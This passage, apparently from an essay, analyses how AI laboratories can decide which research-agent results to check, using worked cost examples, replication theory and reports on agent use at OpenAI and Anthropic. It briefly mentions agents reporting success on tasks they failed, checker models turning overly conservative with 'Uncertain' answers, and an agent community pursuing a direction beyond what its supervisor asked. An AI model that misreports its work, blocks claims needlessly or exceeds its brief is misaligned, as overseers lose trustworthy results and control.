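Crowding does no harm if the leader is the best direction, but an early leader is often ahead by luck. Suppose ten agents each try a different direction, all ten directions are equally good, and the test error has a standard deviation of 4 points. The leader's score will be about 6 points above the average. If the other nine agents then join it, they abandon nine equally good directions because of noise. An inflated score can also make a single optimization loop reject better candidates, but the loop keeps testing them, whereas agents who have all moved to one direction no longer test the others.

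*AutoScientists* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026) describes agents that work without a central planner and share failures as well as successes. They read a common record of experiments, form teams around promising hypotheses and criticise one another's proposals before using computing time on them. The record of failures is meant to stop them from repeating failed experiments, which leaves more capacity for untested ideas.

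In one comparison, AutoScientists and Karpathy's autoresearch tried to improve an already optimized training script for a language model. Scripps AI Enablement reports that AutoScientists accepted seven improvements in 93 experiments and autoresearch accepted none in 100. The seven changes reduced the model's prediction error from 0.9777 to 0.9730 bits per byte, or about 0.5%. Some of that reduction may be luck, since both systems choose changes by their scores.

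Other results suggest that the agents do find real improvements. A method they developed for predicting how mutations affect the binding of one protein raised the correlation with laboratory measurements from 0.747 to 0.840. Without modification, the method also raised the average correlation across all 217 data sets in the benchmark from 0.657 to 0.700. The gain was smaller on the wider test, as is usual for a selected result.

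These comparisons don't show how much sharing failures contributed, because AutoScientists differs from autoresearch in several other ways, including its teams and its reviews of proposals. In the gem experiment, revealing a ruby made players explore less, but revealing a topaz did not. This is some indirect evidence that a list of failures may be less likely to cause crowding than a ranking of successes.

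But sharing failures can spread a false negative. Zollman's four researchers abandoned the better treatment because they all learned of two disappointing results. A common record should therefore include how thoroughly the agents tested a failed idea. Noting that an idea failed once, with one seed and a small model, gives a later agent a reason to try it again, which the word "failed" alone would not.

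Some designers delay sharing instead. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) describes Station, a shared environment for six research agents. A new agent works alone for its first 20 time steps and can read only its own predecessors' records. *A Society of Researchers* (Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone, 2026) describes a community of about 10,000 agents that present their results at periodic conferences, so that they can test different approaches before everyone sees which is ahead. The community also funds agents to replicate or refute earlier results.

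The agents in this community still converged on one idea, building large models from smaller trained ones instead of from scratch, although their human supervisor had asked them only to improve the training of language models. One group reported that this reduced the compute needed by about 30%, but the groups that tested the claim disagree. Asaria and colleagues have not yet compared their community with other ways of organizing agents using the same amount of compute, so nobody knows whether it preserves more good alternatives.

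Delayed sharing can protect only the alternatives that agents think of. Asaria and colleagues cite a study in which only about 5% of 4,000 research ideas from language models were not duplicates. Evans (2026) reports more mixed results in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, for which 6,749 scientists rated ideas that models had derived from the scientists' own papers. Models without step-by-step reasoning produced a narrow set of similar ideas, while reasoning models explored more widely. But unless specifically asked, no model proposed a null hypothesis, the idea that an expected effect does not exist. A laboratory that wants its agents to question the current favourite may have to ask them to.

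### Sampling the abandoned directions

To estimate what it lost by abandoning research directions, a laboratory can test a random sample of them. The sample has to be random because people would otherwise tend to pick the directions they remember fondly, which are probably better than average.

Suppose the laboratory tests 50 of the abandoned directions with an agent that has a detection rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%, and the agent reports eight successes. If a share x of the directions work, the agent should report success on 0.9x + 0.05(1 − x) of them. Setting this equal to 8/50 gives x ≈ 13%, or six or seven good directions in the sample. The 95% interval is wide, from about 3% to 28%. An agent with a false positive rate of 30% would be useless for this purpose, since it would report about 15 successes even if none of the 50 directions worked.

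At $2,000 each, the tests would cost $100,000. If a good direction is worth $500,000, the sample contains more than $600,000 of abandoned value even at the low end of the interval, assuming the laboratory has the capacity to pursue what it finds. To recover that value, the laboratory would still have to work out which of the eight reported successes are real.

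## Deciding how much checking to pay for

A laboratory that uses research agents will receive more reported successes than it can check. The example of directions A and B shows how to decide which checks are worth buying. A is worth $500,000 if it works and nothing if it doesn't, and B is worth $120,000. The agent has just reported that A works. The laboratory can commit its eight weeks to A now, or it can first pay $4,000 for an independent check, a second test that does not share the first test's likely errors. It can decide in five steps:

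1. Ask whether any result of the check would change the decision. If none would, skip it.
2. Estimate how much better the decision would be, on average, with the check.
3. Compare that value with the price of the check and the delay it causes.
4. Judge how many of the first test's errors the check would repeat, and lower the estimate to match.
5. Commit fully, commit in stages or hold back.

### Whether a check could change the decision

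Suppose the check passes 90% of ideas that work and 10% of ideas that don't. If the agent's false positive rate is 30%, every 100 such tests produce 18 true reported successes and 24 false ones. The check passes 16.2 of the true ones and 2.4 of the false ones. A pass therefore raises the chance that A works from 43% to 87%, and a failure lowers it to 8%. A is the better choice only if its chance of working is above 24%, so the laboratory would choose A after a pass and B after a failure.

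With the check, the laboratory earns $259,700 on average. Without it, the laboratory would commit to A and earn $214,300. The check is therefore worth about $45,400, or $41,400 after subtracting its price.

If the agent's false positive rate is 5%, the same check is worth nothing, because the laboratory would choose A whatever the check found. The agent now produces 18 true successes and 4 false ones, and 1.8 of the true and 3.6 of the false would fail the check. After a failed check, A would therefore still have a 33% chance of working and would still be better than B. Even a check that caught every false positive would be useless here if it also rejected a tenth of the ideas that work, because A would have a 31% chance of working after a failure. For a reliable agent, the check needs to be very good at passing real successes. The original check would have to pass about 94% of them to be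 worth anything.

The general formula, for a laboratory that would otherwise choose A, is:

value of the check = (chance the report is false × share of false reports caught × value of B) − (chance the report is true × share of true reports rejected × what A gains over B)

For the agent with the 30% rate, the first part is $61,700 and the second is $16,300. If the result is negative, the check is worth nothing, because the laboratory should ignore it.

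A check can also make a report useful when the laboratory would otherwise ignore it. Suppose the prior is 5% instead of 20%, which makes the 30% agent's reports useless on their own. After a reported success, a pass on the independent check would raise A's chance of working from 14% to 59%, enough to justify switching to A. The check is worth about $36,300 in this case. An unreliable agent can therefore still be useful for ideas that are unlikely to work, if the laboratory uses it only to choose which of them get a better test.

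### The cost of waiting

Waiting for a check can cost more than the check itself. Suppose the check takes a week, everyone is idle in the meantime, and an idle week costs an eighth of what the laboratory would have earned. That loss averages $32,500, so the value of the check falls from $45,400 to about $13,000. If the check takes two weeks, the laboratory should skip it.

The laboratory can avoid most of this loss by starting on A while the check runs. It then loses a week only if the result fails the check and it has to switch to B, which costs $8,400 on average. The check is still worth about $37,000. Waiting makes more sense when starting on A would be expensive or hard to reverse, for example if it meant merging the result into code that other teams use.

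### Checks that repeat the first test's errors

These values depend on the share of the first test's false positives that also pass the check. That share can be much higher than the check's false positive rate on ordinary failed ideas, because whatever caused the errors in the first test may also cause errors in the check.

Suppose the check passes 80% of the agent's false positives instead of 10%. Even if the agent's false positive rate is 30%, a failed check leaves A with a 27% chance of working, which is above the 24% threshold. The check is then worth nothing, because neither result would change the decision. The break-even point is a check that passes about 76% of false positives.

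Running the same code again comes close to this case. Suppose luck alone would give the agent a false positive rate of 5%, and a bug or leaked data raises it to 30%. A rerun with new random seeds will pass every false positive caused by the bug or the leak and 5% of those caused by luck, or about 84% of all the false positives.

A rerun is still worth something if ideas that work nearly always pass again. If 99% of them do, the rerun is worth about $9,200, because a failure lowers A's chance of working to about 5%, which is a good reason to switch to B. Repeating a run is a sensible way to rule out luck, but a pass raises A's chance only from 43% to 47%, so it doesn't confirm that A works.

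Asking a language model to review the report can be even less useful. In Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah's test, a model that saw only the paper was barely more likely to flag flawed projects than others. If we treat flawed projects as false reports, a flag from that model would lower A's chance of working only from 43% to 41%. If the model also saw the logs and code, a flag would lower it to 22%, just below the threshold, and the review would be worth about $4,600. The model that did the original work could be a worse reviewer, since it may accept its own mistakes.

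A second test can make decisions worse. Scannell and Bosley modelled a drug company that develops only the candidates that score well on two tests. If the second test agrees closely with the first but has little connection with success in patients, adding it can lower the share of chosen candidates that succeed, because high scores on the second test then mostly reflect the first test's errors. Agreement between two tests is therefore weak evidence that either is valid.

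A better check changes the parts of the experiment most likely to be wrong. Someone could write new evaluation code from the description of the method, use data the agent never had, or try the method on a larger model. The laboratory can then estimate what share of false positives pass the check by running it on some of the agent's known ones. If 2 of 20 pass, the estimate is 10%, with a 95% interval from about 1% to 32%. Even at 32%, the check would be worth about $31,000, so a test on 20 known false positives is enough to justify buying it here.

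### Choosing which results to check

Human scientists also have to decide which of many findings to test again. *Deciding what to replicate* (Isager, van Aert and colleagues, 2021) defines a claim's replication value as the most we could expect to gain by replicating it. This depends on how valuable certainty about the claim would be and how uncertain the claim is now.

In the A-or-B example, a perfect check is worth the chance that the report is false multiplied by the value of B. That is $68,600 for the agent with a 30% false positive rate and $21,800 for the one with a 5% rate. The laboratory should pay no more than this for any check.

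A credible result can be more worth checking than a doubtful one if acting on it wrongly would cost more. Suppose a laboratory is about to act on two reports. The first has a 90% chance of being false, but acting on it wrongly would cost only $10,000. The second has a 10% chance of being false, but acting on it wrongly would displace $400,000 of other work. A perfect check is worth $9,000 for the first report and $40,000 for the second, so the laboratory should check the second report first.

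This ranking is only a starting point, because real checks make errors. A perfect check of the 5% agent's report is worth $21,800, but the imperfect $4,000 check is worth nothing. Isager and colleagues offer their model as a theoretical basis for choosing studies and leave the practical rules to others. A laboratory is better placed to apply the model than an outside scientist, because it knows which of its projects a result would displace.

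### Committing in stages

A laboratory can also use the early work on A as a check. Suppose the first two weeks always show whether A works, and the laboratory can then switch to B with six weeks left. After a reported success from the 30% agent, this plan is worth $265,700 on average, which is $51,400 more than committing all eight weeks to A.

The $4,000 check adds nothing to this plan, because the laboratory would start on A whatever the result. Even after a failed check, A would still have an 8% chance of working, and two weeks of work on A is worthwhile at any chance above 7.3%.

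Real first stages are less reliable. If the two-week first stage gives a good result for 90% of ideas that work and 20% of those that don't, the staged plan is worth only $23,600 more than full commitment. The independent check is then a better purchase because it costs less than two weeks' work and catches more false positives.

Staging is most valuable when follow-up is expensive. A result that doesn't justify a full commitment can still justify a first stage. Suppose A needs $100,000 of extra computing time. Committing to all of it would be worth $114,300 on average, slightly less than choosing B. If the cost is spread evenly over the eight weeks, the laboratory can stop after spending $25,000, and the plan is worth $208,600 if the first stage always reveals the truth. The plan would still be worth $165,700 if the laboratory had to pay the whole $100,000 in advance.

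These gains disappear if the laboratory carries on after a bad first stage. The people running A will have reasons to ask for another two weeks, and some of those reasons will be good. Before the work begins, the laboratory should write down which result would stop it and who will decide. The first stage also has to be likely to produce that result if the agent's report was false, so it can't consist of more tuning on the agent's original evaluation code.

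### Keeping the second-best direction alive

Switching back to B is harder if nobody has worked on it. If restarting B took two weeks, because people had taken other work and the code was out of date, the laboratory would have four weeks of useful work on B instead of six. It would lose $30,000 each time A turned out to be false, or $17,100 on average. If 5% of the laboratory's capacity is enough to keep B ready during the first two weeks, doing so is well worth the cost of about $2,700 of A's expected value.

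With a small budget, the laboratory can also find out that B is the better direction. Suppose B's average value of $120,000 represents a 24% chance of earning $500,000. The 30% agent can test B for $2,000. If it reports a success, B's chance of working rises to 49%, above A's 43%, and the laboratory should switch. The agent reports a success 44% of the time, which makes the test worth about $12,900. The laboratory would miss that gain if it stopped testing B as soon as A looked promising.

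The laboratory should spend the budget on a direction that could plausibly overtake the leading one. Splitting it among twenty weak ideas would probably leave none of them ready to restart. If the leading direction has passed a good independent check and the alternatives are far behind, the laboratory can reasonably spend the money on the leading direction instead.

### The cost of too much doubt

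Every check rejects some ideas that work. In this example, the loss from missing a working idea is more than three times the loss from a false positive, so a laboratory that checks heavily can easily do worse than one that accepts positive results readily.

Requiring A to pass one check is worth $45,400 before the cost of checking. Requiring it to pass two independent checks with the same error rates is worth $36,900, and requiring three is worth $24,400. The extra checks remove few false positives, because the first has already caught most of them, but each rejects a tenth of the remaining real successes. Stricter acceptance rules also rejected real gains in some of Hu and Tang's prompt-improvement loops.

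A second check is a better use of money after the first one fails than after it passes. In this example, one pass and one failure cancel out, leaving A with a 43% chance of working, which still makes it a better choice than B. A second check after a pass is therefore worthless, because the laboratory would choose A even if that check failed. After a failure, a second check is worth about $15,200, because a pass would lead the laboratory to keep A, which it was about to drop. People tend to recheck passes instead, which would be right if false positives were the more expensive error.

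A check that fails to reach a conclusion can do as much harm as one that rejects too many claims. *Propose, Critique, Falsify*, a 2026 benchmark, tested whether groups of agents make fewer false discoveries when they propose, criticise and try to disprove claims. It used five language models and covered biomedical claims, simulated statistical experiments and judgments of whether an idea was new. Two older models, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, became too conservative under this procedure and often answered "Uncertain". In many conditions, the benchmark could not calculate the share of accepted claims that were false.

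GPT-5.4, by contrast, labelled nearly all claims as valid, and 75% of the claims it accepted were false. Repeated self-refinement increased false discoveries in every model tested, plausibly because a model can revise a claim to meet its own objections without making the claim any truer. These models are no longer the best available, but the results are a good reason to test a new checking system before relying on it. The same procedure made some models too strict and another too lenient, so a laboratory can't assume that a design that worked with one model will work with the next.

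The cost of an abstention depends on how the laboratory responds to it. If the laboratory treats "uncertain" as a failure and chooses B, it gives up $94,300 on average for each reported success from the 30% agent. If it treats "uncertain" as no information, A still has a 43% chance of working and the laboratory loses only the price of the check. The laboratory also loses only that price on a check that approves everything, as long as it doesn't trust the result. If it believes a pass has raised A's chance to 87%, it may skip the staged plan that would have protected it.

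### Whether cheap agents make errors affordable

A laboratory using cheap agents can afford their mistakes without paying for checks if follow-up is also cheap and quickly exposes errors. If a run costs $15, the laboratory can test thousands of ideas, discard the failures and still benefit overall, even with a few false positives among the ideas it keeps. Testing more ideas does find more good ones, but when good ideas are rare, a small improvement in the test can be worth as much as a very large increase in the number of tests.

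Scannell and Bosley showed this with a model of drug discovery. Each candidate has a test score and a true value, such as how well it would work in patients. The test's predictive validity is the correlation between the two across all candidates. A correlation of 1 means the test ranks candidates perfectly, and 0 means it ranks them at random. A company chooses only the highest-scoring candidates. Testing more candidates lets it be more selective, for example by taking the top-scoring 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 100.

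This table applies their formula to a case in which 1% of candidates are good. It shows the share of chosen candidates that are good:

| Predictive validity | Best 1 in 100 | Best 1 in 1,000 | Best 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 9% | 14% | 21% |
| 0.5 | 13% | 23% | 35% |
| 0.6 | 19% | 35% | 52% |

At a predictive validity of 0.5, testing ten times as many candidates raises the share from 23% to 35%. Raising the predictive validity to 0.6 does the same without any extra candidates. With a very poor test, testing more candidates hardly helps. At a predictive validity of 0.1, testing 100 times as many candidates, so that we take the best 1 in 10,000 instead of the best 1 in 100, raises the share only from 1.9% to 2.6%. Raising the predictive validity to 0.2 instead would increase it to 3.4%.

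A good test also beats a series of mediocre ones. In one of Scannell and Bosley's examples, a tenth of candidates are good and each test passes the top tenth. A single test with a correlation of 0.9 needs 14 candidates to find each good one. Three successive tests, each with a correlation of 0.6, need 70, and a larger share of the candidates they pass are bad.

Scannell and Bosley wanted to explain why drug research became less efficient while its tools improved. Over the 1980s and 1990s, the number of drug-like molecules chemists could make per year rose perhaps 800-fold, and testing a molecule against a protein became about ten times cheaper. Yet the inflation-adjusted cost of developing each new drug rose nearly 100-fold between 1950 and 2010. They suggest that researchers were left with less predictive tests, because a test that predicts success in patients soon leads to good treatments,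 and research then moves on to diseases without such a test.

The history fits the model but doesn't prove this explanation, because regulators also became stricter and new drugs now have to compete with good existing ones. The mathematical result is more secure, although it assumes that scores and true values follow bell curves. Scannell and Bosley tried other distributions and often, but not always, got similar results. *Predictive validity in drug discovery* (2022) again concludes that success in finding good candidates is extremely sensitive to the quality of the test. It says drug companies neglect predictive validity partly because they can hardly measure it until projects succeed or fail.

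An AI laboratory might test ideas by how much they improve a small model, when their true value is how much they would improve the large model it wants to build. Running 10 times as many agents on the small model may help less than choosing a small-scale experiment that predicts large-scale results slightly better. A laboratory can measure predictive validity sooner than a drug company can, by trying a range of ideas at both scales. It should include some that scored badly on the small model, since the correlation refers to all candidates. But with 20 ideas, an estimated correlation of 0.5 has a 95% interval from about 0.07 to 0.77, and detecting a difference of 0.1 in correlation would take hundreds of ideas. The laboratory may therefore have to rely partly on judgment about which experiment most resembles the final use.

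### Cheap replication and human review

Agents can make it cheap to check results as well as to produce them. Fa and Culjak argue that an agent that can produce an analysis at almost no cost can also produce serious attempts to refute it, so researchers no longer have much excuse for leaving these out. They cite POPPER, a system that designs a series of tests that could disprove a hypothesis and combines the results while limiting the rate of false confirmations. It performed about as well as bioinformaticians with doctorates and took a fraction of the time.

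But POPPER only analyses existing data. Fa and Culjak warn that further analysis can't replace new experiments when the data are consistent with several explanations. This is less of a problem in machine learning, where an agent can often run the new experiment itself. If the $4,000 check cost $40, the laboratory could afford to check far more of its results. But a check that passed 80% of the first test's false positives would still be of little use, however many times the laboratory ran it.

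Agent work at OpenAI is growing quickly. The company said in its September report that its research organization was using 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday by mid-August, although agents had worked fewer hours than people until June. The Rundown AI reports that the average had reached 5.7 agent workdays per researcher per day in OpenAI's November figures. A researcher who spent an entire eight-hour day reviewing this work would have about 84 minutes for each agent workday. Running time is a poor measure of useful output, but researchers have limited time to review whatever the agents produce.

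In the September report, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. By October, agents completed 35% of delegated tasks of that length without help, up from 13% in March. Some of that increase may have come from researchers getting better at choosing which tasks to delegate, rather than from better agents. The figures also don't separate obvious failures from false positives, where an agent reports success on a task it failed.

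Agents are better at some parts of replication than others. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for running models. A laboratory that repeats a training run could therefore let agents do much of the monitoring while a person decides whether the experiment tests the right thing. The Rundown AI reports that researchers interviewed by OpenAI still criticised the agents' research judgment and complained about "AI slop".

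The best evidence that errors have been tolerable so far comes from Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at about 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, as Lorica explains in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). However much false positives slowed the company's research, they did not cancel out these gains.

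That estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Much of the evidence also concerns tasks with clear answers, where false results are easiest to catch. It provides little information about research without a clear metric, or about better directions that Anthropic might have abandoned.

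It is also unclear whether human review is already slowing these companies down. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

OpenAI's October release of mathematical results is a small example of how the work of review can grow. On the day it withdrew the three flawed manuscripts, the company also revised 14 others, and made more corrections later that month. Mathematics is a favourable case because many of the proofs came in a form a computer could check. When a result has no such check, someone has to design one, and cheaper agents will reduce that cost only if they can recognise which experiment would prove the result wrong.
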